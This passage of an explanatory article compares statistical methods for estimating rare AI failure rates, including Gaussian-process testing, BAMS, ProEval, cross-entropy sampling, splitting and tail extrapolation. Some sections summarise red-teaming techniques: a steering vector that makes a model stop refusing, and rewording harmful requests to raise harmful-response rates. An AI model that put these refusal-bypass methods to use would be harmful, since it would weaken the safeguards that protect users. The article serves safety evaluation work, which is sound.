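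In that example, Ma and Candès calculate the expected errors from the classifier's own probabilities. If the classifier gives an input a failure probability of zero, the input adds nothing to the variance that the optimisation minimises. With the predictions in the running example, OPAL would therefore give the unflagged prompts as few tests as its curve allows, although 93% of the variance comes from them.

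The confidence intervals from these methods also rely on the estimate following a bell curve. Zrnic and Candès state that the condition for this in the sequential case is that no single term contributes a disproportionate share of the variance. Approval ratings easily meet this condition, but the half-and-half campaign doesn't, because the rare draws of unflagged failures account for most of the variance, and 1,000 tests are far too few for the bell curve to apply.

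## What has been found when these methods were tried on AI systems?

Most of the evidence so far comes from mathematical functions, engineering simulations and classifiers whose errors are fairly common. Three projects have used Gaussian processes on AI systems both to find failures and to estimate how often they occur. One tested a runway-detecting neural network, another self-driving software, and the third language models. All three reported needing far fewer tests than random testing. But the failure rates were mostly well above the 0.1% of the running example, and only part of each reduction came from testing where the surrogate was uncertain.

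### Three rules for a runway detector

An aircraft that lands itself can work out its position by finding the runway in images from a forward-facing camera. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues estimated how often a neural network built for this job would miss the runway in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023). Two of them worked at Xwing, which was developing an autonomous cargo aircraft and using the method to support the aircraft's certification in the United States.

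Bayesian safety validation fits a Gaussian process to pass/fail verdicts and runs three tests per round, one for each of three rules:

1. **Uncertainty.** Test the input with the highest s(x) · p(x)^(1/αt), where s is the surrogate's standard deviation, t is the number of the round and α is a constant. This is the maximum-variance rule with extra weight on common inputs, which fades as the rounds go by.
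2. **Boundary.** Test the input with the highest [P(1 − P) + 0.1s] · p(x)^(1/αt), where P is the predicted probability of failure. This favours inputs where P is near one half.
3. **Failure region.** Draw an input at random from the region where P + 0.1s is at least one half, in proportion to p(x)(P + 0.1s).

Because the kernel settings stay fixed, the first rule on its own would produce the same list of tests whatever the results. The surrogate starts with a failure probability of 50% everywhere. This is far too high for a rare failure, but it makes untested areas look like a failure boundary, so the second rule selects tests there until a real boundary is found.

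If the system always gives the same result on the same input, the method estimates the failure rate from the surrogate's predictions. The surrogate predicts a pass or a failure at each of 250,000 points on a grid over the input space, and the method adds up the shares of use for the points where it predicts a failure. Moss and colleagues call this importance sampling because it weights each point by its share of use. But the weights apply to predictions, not to test results, so the estimate is a surrogate average, and the proof that weighting removes bias doesn't cover it.

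For systems that behave randomly, the method weights the real results instead. In a small decision-making problem where the system failed about 0.041% of the time, roughly 9% of the method's tests produced failures. Its estimate also varied less than that of random testing, while using fewer runs.

The runway test had two inputs, the angle of descent and the distance to the runway. A flight simulator turned each pair of values into an image, and the network failed if it didn't detect the runway. It failed 571 of 999 tests, or 57%, but the estimated failure rate was 0.58%. If that estimate is right, the raw share was almost 100 times too high, and random testing would have found only about six failures in the same number of tests.

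Nobody knows the true rate. The estimate settled after just over 400 tests, but it could also have settled if the surrogate had missed a failure region. About 17,000 random simulations would have given an independent check with a standard error of 10% of the rate. Moss and colleagues stress that the figure depends heavily on the operating distribution, which they assumed rather than fitted to flight data. That distribution covers variation in angle and distance, but not in weather, time of day or airport.

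### How close the estimates came to known rates

Moss and colleagues also tried the method on three two-dimensional problems with known failure rates. The table gives the error in the estimated rate after 999 tests, as a percentage of the true rate. All columns use the same surrogate and differ only in how the tests were chosen.

| Failure regions | Random points | Sobol sequence | Three rules |
|---|---|---|---|
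| One, shaped like the runway detector's | 26% | 51% | 0.7% |
| Two squares | 17% | 27% | 0.7% |
| Three smooth regions | 4.9% | 0.8% | 0.1% |

These results are excellent, but finding a first failure was easy. Of the tests scattered at random over the whole input space, about 34% failed on the first problem and about 5% on the other two. Failures on the first problem are so rare in use that 252,500 random draws from the operating distribution gave no usable estimate, yet they fill about a third of the input space. As with the four-branch function, the hard part was drawing the boundary precisely. A failure region hidden among common inputs would be a much harder test of the method.

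They then tried the rules singly and in combination on the two squares, with 90 tests and five repeats:

| Rules used | Share of tests that failed | Error in the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 4% | 4.4% |
| Boundary | 41% | 94% |
| Failure region | 71% | 22% |
| Uncertainty and boundary | 19% | 18% |
| Uncertainty and failure region | 32% | 10% |
| Boundary and failure region | 44% | 25% |
| All three | 30% | 3.6% |

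Choosing tests by uncertainty alone estimated the failure rate nearly as well as using all three rules together, and better than any pair, but it was by far the worst choice for finding failures. The boundary rule alone tended to keep testing around one failure region.

With only five repeats, the difference between 4.4% and 3.6% could be due to chance. The uncertainty rule's weighting by use probably also contributed to its good result, since the Sobol sequence had an error of 27% on the same problem with eleven times as many tests.

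### Driving logs: find failures first, then measure the rate

*Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling* (Sinha, Nikdel and colleagues, 2024), from the self-driving car company Waymo, describes a method called BAMS that separates the search for failures from the estimate of their rate. BAMS first trains a surrogate model on a small number of tests. It then freezes the surrogate and uses it to set the selection probabilities for a larger set of weighted tests.

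The test pool was 44,911 short segments of logged driving. Each segment had 32 simulated replays in which the driving software and other road users could behave differently. Each replay was scored based on the time to collision at its most dangerous moment, and the segment's score was the 25th percentile of its 32 replay scores. The threshold was 0.43, chosen so that 1% of segments, about 449, counted as failures. A neural network converted each segment into 512 numbers, and a second network compressed these to 12 for the Gaussian process.

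In the first stage, BAMS chooses the tests that should most reduce the average of P(1 − P) over the pool. This is a form of stepwise uncertainty reduction, so it favours tests that are informative about many similar segments. The reason for using this average is the inequality

Var(r̂) ≤ Σ p(x) P(x) (1 − P(x)),

where r̂ is the failure rate implied by the surrogate, and the variance is the surrogate's own uncertainty about that rate. Computing the variance exactly would mean working out how the predictions for about a billion pairs of segments vary together. The right-hand side needs only one term per segment.

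BAMS can also run a smaller test that uses only five of the 32 replays and gives a noisier result. The rule picks the test with the largest expected reduction per replay. The first stage had a budget equal to 50 full tests, split into 20 on random segments and then two batches of 15 chosen by the rule.

Twenty random segments contain a failure in only about 18% of campaigns, but the graded score lets the search begin before any failure has been found. The average score of the tested segments fell from 5.0 in the first batch to 1.5 in the third. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the method would be of limited use with only pass/fail verdicts.

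In the second stage, BAMS draws 2,246 segments with probability proportional to P(x)^2.5, runs the full test on each, and multiplies each failure by its importance weight. This weighting keeps the estimate unbiased even if the surrogate is badly wrong, as long as every failing segment has some chance of being drawn.

### What "15 times narrower" means

On average, the second stage found 51% of the failures in the pool, or about 230. Random selection found about 5%, and the claim that BAMS discovers ten times as many issues comes from this comparison. The standard error of the estimated failure rate was 9% of the rate.

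Sinha and colleagues also report that the variance of the estimate was 15 times lower than with random sampling and six times lower than with ordinary importance sampling. Both comparisons flatter the method. The variance of a plain random sample, divided by the square of the rate, is

(1 − r) / (n r) = 0.99 / (2,246 × 0.01) = 0.044.

The figure for BAMS is 0.0085, about five times lower. The paper's random baseline has 0.135, probably because it gave every segment a random score and sampled in proportion to the scores, which makes the weights vary for no benefit. The importance-sampling baseline, which used a model of how difficult each segment was for earlier software, has 0.054, so it was less precise than plain random sampling would have been.

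The fivefold reduction in tests is still valuable, since both stages of BAMS together use about 2,300 tests, while independent random testing would need about 11,600 for the same precision.

Sampling to estimate the rate also meant finding fewer failures. Running only the 2,246 segments with the highest predicted failure probabilities would have found about 80% of the failures instead of 51%. But most segments would then have had no chance of selection, so no weighting could have recovered the rate.

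The exponent of 2.5 is a weakness. With accurate probabilities, the best exponent is 0.5, so the success of 2.5 suggests that the surrogate's probabilities were much too similar across segments. Sinha and colleagues chose the value that gave the lowest variance on this pool, where they already knew every result. A tester with a new system can't choose the exponent this way, and a high exponent makes missed failures more damaging. If the surrogate gives one failing segment a tenth of the probability it gives another, BAMS draws the first segment 316 times less often, compared with about three times less often at an exponent of 0.5.

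They suggest letting the sampler adapt during the second stage too. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) studies combining adaptive importance sampling with a Gaussian process fitted to graded scores.

### Language models: learning from other models' results

ProEval, from Huang and colleagues at Google DeepMind, uses the fact that language models tend to fail on the same questions. A company testing a new model on an old benchmark often already has results from other models, and ProEval builds the Gaussian process from them. The prior mean for each question is the share of earlier models that failed it. The kernel value for two questions is the covariance of their results across those models.

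For example, suppose four earlier models have answered three questions. Models 1 and 2 failed questions A and B but passed C, while models 3 and 4 did the opposite. The predicted probability that a new model fails is therefore 50% for each question. If the new model fails A, and results have no noise, the prediction becomes 100% for B and 0% for C, so neither needs to be tested.

This explains how ProEval can work with very few tests. With ten earlier models, nine noise-free tests on suitable questions are enough to reduce the predictive variance to zero across the whole benchmark. But the variance is zero only because the Gaussian process assumes that the new model's results are a combination of patterns already seen in the earlier models.

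To choose the next question, ProEval finds the one that would most reduce the variance of the average score. For a question x, the reduction is

c̄(x)² / (s²(x) + σ²),

where c̄(x) is the average covariance between the result at x and the results on all the questions, given the tests so far. ProEval then estimates the failure rate by Bayesian quadrature.

Huang and colleagues tested 16 models on up to nine benchmarks each, covering mathematics, law, reasoning, images and safety judgements. The benchmarks had between 700 and 2,000 questions, and each method used only 1% of them, or 7 to 20 questions. Averaged over the 140 combinations of model and benchmark, the error was 7.5 percentage points for random testing and 3.8 for ProEval. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model they studied most closely, the errors were 6.7 and 1.5 points. Two versions of active testing with LURE had an average error of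 about 8 points on that model, so weighting did slightly worse than random testing with so few tests.

### One percentage point is too coarse

ProEval's main result is that, for Gemini 2.5 Flash on four benchmarks, it needed 8 to 65 times fewer tests than other methods to bring the error down to one percentage point. The count stops when the error first reaches that level, but a tester who doesn't know the true rate can't tell when that happens, and the error can rise again afterwards. At the 1% budget, the error was above one point on three of the four benchmarks.

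An accuracy target of one percentage point is useless for rare failures. If the true rate is 0.1%, a tester could meet the target by running no tests and reporting zero. An estimate of 1% would also meet it, although that is ten times too high.

The problem already appears at failure rates of a few per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed about 2.9% of the questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With 13 tests, neither method gave a useful estimate of this rate. ProEval's estimate was off by 3.1 percentage points, slightly more than if it had reported zero, and random testing was off by 2.9 points because none of its campaigns found a failure.

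### Models that fail differently

The prior can also make the estimate worse. On GSM8K, ProEval's error for Gemma 3 12B was 29.8 points, compared with 6.3 for random testing. This is negative transfer, in which data from one task or model harms predictions for another. Gemma 3 12B is a small model, and its mistakes followed a different pattern from those of the larger models that supplied most of the prior. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model, ProEval's average error was 8.1 points, compared with 7.6 for random testing.

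To reduce the risk, ProEval compares the new model with earlier ones on other benchmarks and builds the prior only from models with similar results. If it finds fewer than three such models, it gives no estimate. In an experiment with priors built from two models, a poor pair gave errors up to 100 times as large as those from the best pair.

The grouping is an imperfect predictor of ProEval's accuracy. On one benchmark, it would classify Gemma 3 12B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Qwen3 32B as outliers, but ProEval's average error on Qwen3 32B was only 1.6 points, compared with 7.9 for random testing.

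Careful grouping can't solve a more basic problem with rare failures, which is that ProEval misses failures on questions that every earlier model passed. New kinds of failure are often the main reason for testing a new model. If every earlier model passed a question, its prior mean is 0 and so is its covariance with every other question, so ProEval's selection rule gives no reason to test it. Even if a tester ran the question and the model failed, the formula would treat the failure as noise and keep predicting a pass. Suppose every earlier model had passed the same 60 of the 100 failing prompts in the running example. Those 60 would add nothing to the estimated rate, however many tests the tester ran.

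When no earlier results exist for a benchmark, ProEval can use text embeddings to measure how similar the questions are. With unmodified embeddings, its error for Gemini 2.5 Flash was larger than that of random testing on seven of nine benchmarks, averaging 10.6 points compared with 6.7 for random testing. The same version did better than random testing over all 16 models, with an average error of 5.5 points, but there it could usually base its starting guess for each question on other models' results. In a separate trial on Gemini 2.5 Flash, where each benchmark was treated as completely new and the model had no earlier results, it did better than random testing on six benchmarks and worse on three.

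### What "unbiased" means in ProEval's theorem

Huang and colleagues prove that their estimate is unbiased, but the word has a different meaning here from its meaning in importance weighting. The theorem assumes that the results of every model, old and new, are random draws from one Gaussian process, and that ProEval has to learn this process from the earlier models. It then states that

E[r̂] = E[r | test results].

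The right-hand side is the estimate that a tester would make from the same results if they knew the true Gaussian process, not the model's failure rate r. The theorem therefore shows that learning the prior from a limited number of models introduces no bias on average. It does not show how far this tester's estimate is from r.

Suppose that earlier models failed 5% of the time, the new model fails 0.1% of the time, and the tests move the estimate 80% of the way from 5% to 0.1%. The estimate is then about 1.1%, eleven times too high. Repeating the tests doesn't help, because ProEval chooses the same questions each time. Overestimates for unusually reliable models may cancel underestimates for unreliable ones across many models, but that doesn't help a company reporting one model's failure rate. Importance weighting, by contrast, is unbiased for each system and requires no assumptions about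 earlier systems.

The theorem also limits how far ProEval's estimate can be from the ideal tester's. The formula requires at least three more earlier models than tests. The experiments used at most 15 earlier models, and eight of the nine benchmarks used at least 13 tests, so the formula doesn't apply to those eight. Even where it does apply, the limit is very loose. For 13 tests on a benchmark the size of GSM8K, it takes about 1.6 million earlier models to guarantee with 95% confidence that the two estimates differ by less than 100 percentage points. Huang and colleagues accept that the limit can be loose and rely on the experiments to show that ProEval is accurate.

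### Searching for failures without measuring the rate

ProEval uses a different selection rule to find failures. It keeps only the inputs where μ(x) + βs(x) reaches the threshold that defines a failure. A larger β lets in more doubtful inputs. From the inputs it keeps, ProEval tests the one with the highest predictive variance. The predicted mean limits the search to likely failures, and the variance spreads the tests out within that set.

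Choosing tests by uncertainty found more failures than random testing on questions from existing benchmarks. With 100 tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 30% of the chosen GSM8K questions, compared with 7% of random ones. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning, it failed 48% of the chosen questions and 17% of the random ones. The failures found by choosing tests were less varied than those from random testing.

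ProEval can also give the most promising questions to another language model and prompt it to write harder ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed on 28% of the new mathematics questions, compared with 6% when the same generator worked from randomly chosen examples, so most of the improvement came from the choice of examples. Another version prompts the model for questions on a variety of topics. It produced more varied failures, but on StrategyQA 26% of the questions from one form of it caused failures, compared with 30% from a generator with no guidance.

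These shares depend on the quality of the generated questions. Four of the researchers checked 80 questions and found that the generator's answer was wrong on eight. They argue that this doesn't inflate the failure count, because the tested model also answered seven of the eight incorrectly and used faulty reasoning on the eighth. But a question can itself be faulty. One published example asks how much of a rug is left over after the designer puts in four square panels, but doesn't give the size of the panels.

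Generated questions can't be used to estimate a failure rate. Nobody knows how often users would ask them or how likely the generator was to produce them, so the importance weights can't be calculated.

### How much did choosing the tests contribute?

Each of the three projects fitted the same kind of surrogate to randomly chosen tests and to tests chosen by its own rule. This separates the effect of how the tests were chosen from the effect of using a surrogate.

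| | Random testing alone | Surrogate with random tests | Surrogate with chosen tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian safety validation, error in the rate (two squares) | Not reported | 17% | 0.7% |
| BAMS, share of all failures found | 5% | 46% | 51% |
| BAMS, variance divided by squared rate | 0.044 | 0.014 | 0.009 |
| ProEval, average error in percentage points | 7.5 | 5.0 | 3.8 |

The choice of tests matters most in Bayesian safety validation, because it has no earlier data and fits its surrogate model only to the test results. One of its three rules for choosing tests picks predicted failures, and another picks points along the boundary of the predicted failure region.

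In BAMS, a surrogate trained on random tests already finds nine times as many failures as random testing. Most of the gain in discovery therefore comes from the segment descriptions that a network had learned from driving data, the graded score, and the decision to concentrate the second stage on predicted failures, rather than from choosing the tests. The replays that take little compute also help. Without them, the surrogate found 37% of failures when trained on random tests and 39% when trained on chosen ones. Choosing the tests did more to make the estimated failure rate precise, cutting its variance by a factor of 1.7 with these replays and about six without them, although the second figure is very uncertain.

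The choice of tests made a bigger difference to finding failures on an artificial two-dimensional problem, where the two failure regions lay far from typical inputs. When tests that needed few resources were available, the share of failures found rose from 54% to 100%.

ProEval shows most clearly how much uncertainty contributes, because it uses only uncertainty to choose tests when estimating the rate. About two thirds of its improvement over random testing comes from using other models' results, even with tests chosen at random, and the remaining third comes from choosing tests by uncertainty. The gain from choosing tests this way depends on a good prior. When the prior was based on unmodified text embeddings, the average error for Gemini 2.5 Flash was 10.6 points with tests chosen by uncertainty and 9.2 with random tests.

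## When do other rare-event methods do better?

Other methods can do better than a Gaussian process when a tester can run many thousands of tests, or when failures depend more on chance in the model's responses than on the prompt. To choose among them, a tester has to distinguish the share of prompts on which a system fails from the probability that a given prompt produces a bad response if people keep sending it.

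Suppose two chatbots each have a failure rate of 0.1%. The first always fails on 100 of the 100,000 prompts in the pool and never on the rest. The second has a 0.1% chance of failing on any run of any prompt. Choosing prompts well makes the first chatbot much easier to test, but it can't help with the second because all prompts are equally informative. Only a better way of sampling responses can reduce the number of tests the second chatbot needs.

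Real models lie between these extremes. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to several models in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 random responses to each request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%.

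### The cross-entropy method: learning from the failures found so far

Kim and colleagues estimate the failure rate over a whole set of prompts with the cross-entropy method, which turns the failures found so far into selection probabilities for the next tests. For their arithmetic problems with blanks, the procedure is:

1. Make every value of every blank equally likely.
2. Draw a batch of prompts, test them and keep the failures.
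3. For each blank, calculate the share of failures that had each value, counting each failure by its importance weight.
4. Move the selection probabilities a tenth of the way towards those shares.
5. Run steps 2 to 4 ten times.
6. Mix in a random reserve of 10%, 30% or 50%, and estimate the failure rate from the weighted results.

In the juggling problem, one blank is a fraction with 31 possible values, so the probability of drawing 2/7 is initially 3.2%. About 82% of gpt-oss-20b-low's failures occur when the fraction is 2/7. If each batch contains enough failures to show this, the probability of drawing 2/7 rises to about 11% after one round and 55% after ten. With a 10% reserve, failures at 2/7 then have a weight of 0.065 and failures at other fractions have a weight of 1.9. Considering this blank alone, the variance is about 2.5 times lower than under random testing. Most of the remaining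 variance comes from the 18% of failures at other fractions.

More rounds wouldn't necessarily help. If the probability of 2/7 rose to 82%, this blank would bring no gain, because the tester would be drawing in proportion to the probability of failure. Drawing this way beats random testing only if it singles out prompts that fail most of the time, so the method has to find the right combination of several blanks.

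Majority voting makes such prompts easier to find, because it removes occasional mistakes and leaves those that a model makes almost every time. The table shows how many times fewer tests Kim and colleagues' method needed than random testing for a confidence interval of the same width, with a 10% reserve.

| Model and problem | Votes per test | Failure rate | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, fruit harvest | 4 | 0.87% | 1.06 times |
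| | 8 | 0.13% | 2.75 times |
| | 16 | 0.095% | 156 times |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, fish lengths | 4 | 0.15% | 3.7 times |
| | 8 | 0.090% | 6.5 times |
| | 16 | 0.061% | 16 times |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, popcorn | 4 | 5.5% | 1.12 times |
| | 8 | 3.4% | 0.99 times |
| | 16 | 2.6% | 1.00 times |

The 156-fold saving is exceptional. With 16 votes, almost all of Gemini's failures on the harvest problem came from one multiplication, 35 × 43. On the popcorn problem, its failures were spread over many values, and the method saved nothing. The lowest saving in any setting was 0.95-fold, meaning the method needed slightly more tests than random testing.

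A test with 16 votes takes 16 runs of the model but is counted as one test in these figures. Kim and colleagues expect the method to be less effective for single responses, which are what most chatbot users see.

They checked their 99% confidence intervals by drawing 100 independent sets of tests for each sample size and counting how many intervals contained a reference rate. They computed that rate from a billion draws of stored model outputs, and reported savings only where at least 98 of the 100 intervals contained it. This check is valuable but coarse, because with 100 sets, a method whose intervals contain the true rate only 97% of the time would still pass about 42% of the time. A tester with a new system can't repeat the check, because it requires already knowing the failure rate.

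The method also updates its selection probabilities only when a batch contains failures. In the running example, ten batches of 100 would use up the budget of 1,000 tests, and the first batch would usually contain no failures. Kim and colleagues used batches of 500 to 100,000. They left out nine combinations of model and problem that had no failures in 100,000 tests, and the lowest failure rate they measured was 0.017%, well above the one in 100,000 that their title refers to.

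### Sampling bad responses to a single prompt

Angell and colleagues estimate the probability of a harmful response to one prompt by applying importance weights to responses instead of prompts. They make an unsafe version of the model by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The vector makes the model less likely to refuse requests that it would normally refuse. They then sample responses from the unsafe version and weight each harmful one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version. To keep the weights moderate, they can blend the two models' word probabilities or switch back to the original model after the first few words.

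With 1,000 responses per prompt, most estimates agreed with those from 10,000 direct samples, and the reported overall saving was 10 to 20 times. However, the comparison leaves out prompts for which direct sampling found no harmful response. The method produced estimates as low as 5 in a trillion, which are too low to confirm by direct sampling. It also requires access to the model's weights, which outside testers of commercial models usually lack.

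Splitting methods don't need an unsafe model. They work with a graded score and break one rare event into a series of more common ones. If failure means a score of at least t, and L₁, L₂ and so on are intermediate levels, then

Pr(score ≥ t) = Pr(score ≥ L₁) × Pr(score ≥ L₂ | score ≥ L₁) × … × Pr(score ≥ t | score ≥ last level).

The program generates a set of samples, discards those below the first level, and replaces them with altered copies of the survivors, then repeats this at the next level. Suppose a failure has a probability of one in 100,000, and 10% of the samples pass each of five levels. If the samples were independent, 1,000 per level would give a standard error of about 21% of the failure probability. Direct sampling would need about 2.2 million samples for the same precision, compared with 5,000 here. In practice the copies resemble each other, so the method needs more than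 5,000.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea while the model is still writing. The method starts many responses to the same prompt, pauses at regular intervals, and groups the unfinished responses by how likely they look to end badly. It then keeps more copies in the groups that look more likely to end badly and fewer in the others, without changing each group's total weight.

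For example, suppose 100 unfinished responses each have a weight of 0.01, and four of them look dangerous. The program replaces the four with 50 copies that share their total weight of 0.04, so each copy has a weight of 0.0008. It reduces the other 96 to 50 that share the remaining 0.96. The model then finishes each response independently. If ten of the copies turn out harmful and none of the other responses do, the estimate is 10 × 0.0008, or 0.8%.

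Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased no matter how the responses are grouped. But one harmful response in the harmless-looking group would have a weight of 0.0192, which would more than triple the estimate in this example. Poor grouping therefore causes the same problem as a surrogate that misses failures.

Several groupings were tested on a small model that writes children's stories. For one opening, the probability of a toxic continuation was about 1.24 in 100,000. Each method used 14,336 responses, and the table summarises 40 repeats. The figure for direct sampling was calculated with the usual standard error formula.

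| Method | Average estimate, per 100,000 | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | 1.24 | 2.94 |
| Weighted ensemble, grouped by activations and later by toxicity score | 1.29 | 2.00 |
| Weighted ensemble, grouped by toxicity score only | 1.86 | 4.79 |
| Weighted ensemble, grouped at random | 2.14 | 7.00 |
| Method of Angell and colleagues | 1.67 | 3.72 |

The best grouping was about 2.2 times as efficient as direct sampling. Grouping by toxicity score alone was less efficient than direct sampling, probably because it is hard to predict how a story will end from its first few words. Even with the best grouping, the error in a single run is typically larger than the probability being estimated. The paper emphasises that the average over 40 runs was within 4% of the reference value, but a tester would normally run the method once.

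On three harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 responses each, the estimates for the two more common failures varied about as much as direct sampling estimates would, or slightly more. For the rarest failure, with a rate of 0.25%, they varied less than half as much. There were only five repeats, but the pattern fits the theory that these methods become more useful as failures become rarer.

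Weighted ensembles have another advantage if the definition of failure later widens. When Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold and reused their old samples, the best estimates stayed within 2% of the new probability. Reused samples from the unsafe-model method gave an estimate 58% too low, because that method concentrated on the original kind of failure.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that modifies finished responses. It repeatedly cuts a response at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the new response according to its score. It then combines samples from several runs that favour extreme scores to different degrees. The paper tests the method by estimating how often a children's story model produces text that is hard to read.

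### How to score an estimate of a tiny probability

Comparing these methods requires a way to score their errors. When the true failure rate is one in a million, squared error gives an estimate of zero almost the same score as a correct estimate. Error in the logarithm of the rate separates the two, but it is infinite whenever a method estimates zero, which often happens when failures are rare.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a penalty that avoids both problems. For a true probability q and an estimate p, it is

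B = ∫ (u − q)(u + ε)^(−α) du, from u = q to u = p.

The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite when p is zero. The average over many failures multiplies each penalty by q^(α − 2), so that a tenfold error adds about the same amount at a probability of one in a million as at one in a billion. The penalty is a proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster can't lower their expected penalty by reporting anything other than their best estimate.

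The setting α controls how much worse it is to underestimate than to overestimate. If ε is negligible and α is 1.5, an estimate ten times too low gets the same penalty as one ten times too high. With α at 2, the underestimate gets almost five times the penalty.

This choice changed which method did best. Parulekar and Liu used splitting to estimate the share of inputs for which a given word is a small model's most likely next word. Each input has one fixed result, so this is a failure rate across prompts rather than across repeated responses to the same prompt. The true shares were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. With α at 1.5, their splitting method beat the older methods on two of three models and tied with the best of them on the third. With α at 2, an older method that tends to overestimate did better. A safety team that fears missed risks more than false alarms might reasonably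 prefer the older method. Calculating the penalty requires the true probability, so researchers can use it to compare methods on a benchmark but not to check an estimate for a new system.

### Which prompts deserve repeated sampling?

Sampling every prompt thousands of times is rarely practical. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) looked for prompts that had passed a few times but might still fail. They ran 5,694 safety prompts five times each, then 150 times each in a separate experiment.

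| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses, 5 runs per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Unsafe responses, 150 runs per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts seen to fail, 5 runs | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts seen to fail, 150 runs | 1,554 | 290 |

The extra runs hardly changed the estimated failure rate, but they revealed two to three times as many prompts that can fail. With a fixed number of runs, a tester who only wants the failure rate does best to use each run on a new, randomly drawn prompt.

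To decide which prompts to run again, Broadwater and Broadwater trained a model on the results of the five runs, using each prompt's wording and embedding, and used it to rank the prompts that had passed all five. The top 10% contained 25.4% of Qwen's hidden failures and 18.7% of Gemma's, compared with the 10% expected from random choice. For Qwen, ranking prompts by their similarity to known failures did almost as well, which is some evidence that failures cluster in text embeddings.

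Errors by the automated judge may account for some of the hidden failures. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe response in 10,000 would make about 1.5% of prompts appear to fail at least once in 150 runs. For comparison, 3.8% of the Gemma prompts that passed the first five runs later failed.

### Extrapolating from the worst scores

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small random sample of prompts to estimate how likely the worst prompts in a large deployment are to produce a bad response. They find the probability of a bad response for each sampled prompt, and convert each probability P into the score −log(−log P). For the ten highest scores, they fit a straight line relating the score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that exceed it. Extending the line gives a forecast for rarer prompts.

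For example, suppose one prompt in 100 has a failure probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. On a straight line, it shrinks by a third again with each further factor of ten. Without having seen a serious failure, the tester would forecast a failure probability of about 0.2% for the worst prompt in 10,000 and about 6.5% for the worst in a million.

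Jones and colleagues tested this method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability of a harmful output among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. In most experiments they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which can be calculated directly from the model's word probabilities. Measuring the probability of any harmful answer takes many more runs of the model.

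They also forecast the probability of at least one failure in n uses. When failures are rare, this probability is about 1 − exp(−nr), where r is the failure rate, so the forecast can be converted into an estimate of r. For example, a forecast of 63% for a million uses implies a failure rate of about one in a million.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) explain in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that chance tends to make the forecast too high, because the method treats the highest score in a sample of 1,000 as a one-in-1,000 event when it is typically rarer. They also explain that the forecast can be too high or too low if the true relationship curves. The conference abstract, under the earlier title *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, notes that forecasting too high is the safer error.

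The forecast can be far too low if a rare kind of dangerous prompt is missing from the sample. In one of Schwarzer and Niekum's experiments, such prompts made up 0.32% of the total. A sample of 44 prompts misses them 87% of the time, while a deployment of 891 prompts includes at least one 94% of the time. The problem also appeared with real toxic messages from WildChat. They forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models.

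Their remedy is to fine-tune the model until the forecast becomes accurate. A version that changes the model as little as possible cut the squared error on the WildChat prompts by a factor of 3.2. But as they acknowledge, training against a risk score can make the score a worse measure of the real risk, so a tester would need separate checks.

### How these methods compare with Gaussian processes

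The experiments don't include a direct contest on the same AI system, but their requirements differ enough to guide a choice.

| | Gaussian process | Cross-entropy method | Splitting and weighted ensembles | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affordable tests | Tens to a few thousand | Several thousand to a million | Thousands of samples, often for one prompt | Hundreds of prompts, each with an estimated probability |
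| Inputs | Few dimensions, or a compact description that reflects failures | Templates with separate blanks | Any prompt, if a score shows progress towards failure | Any random sample from use |
| Results | Preferably graded | Pass/fail is enough | Graded | A failure probability for each prompt |
| Pattern of failures | Close to each other | Concentrated on a few values | Preceded by warning signs | No new kind among the rarest prompts |

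If graded scores are available, a Gaussian process is usually the better choice for 1,000 tests or fewer because it can learn from passes, as BAMS did with driving scores. A standard Gaussian process becomes impractical at 100,000 tests, because refitting it would take about a million times as many operations as at 1,000, while the cross-entropy method only has to count failures.

The cross-entropy method also works better when there are many blanks. The fruit harvest problem has 81,000 versions, but the method has to learn only 84 selection probabilities, one for each value of each blank. But it treats the blanks as independent, so if a model failed on 35 × 43 and 20 × 17, the method would also run many tests on 35 × 17 and 20 × 43. A Gaussian process with a suitable kernel could predict the first two failures without predicting failures on the other two problems.

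Free text has no blanks, so the cross-entropy method would need another adjustable way to generate prompts with known probabilities. A Gaussian process on embeddings can use free text directly, but a model may behave differently on prompts with similar meanings. When Angell and colleagues rewrote harmful requests without changing their meaning, the probability of a harmful response often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, it rose from about one in a million to 19%. ProEval partly avoids this problem by using other models' results to measure similarity.

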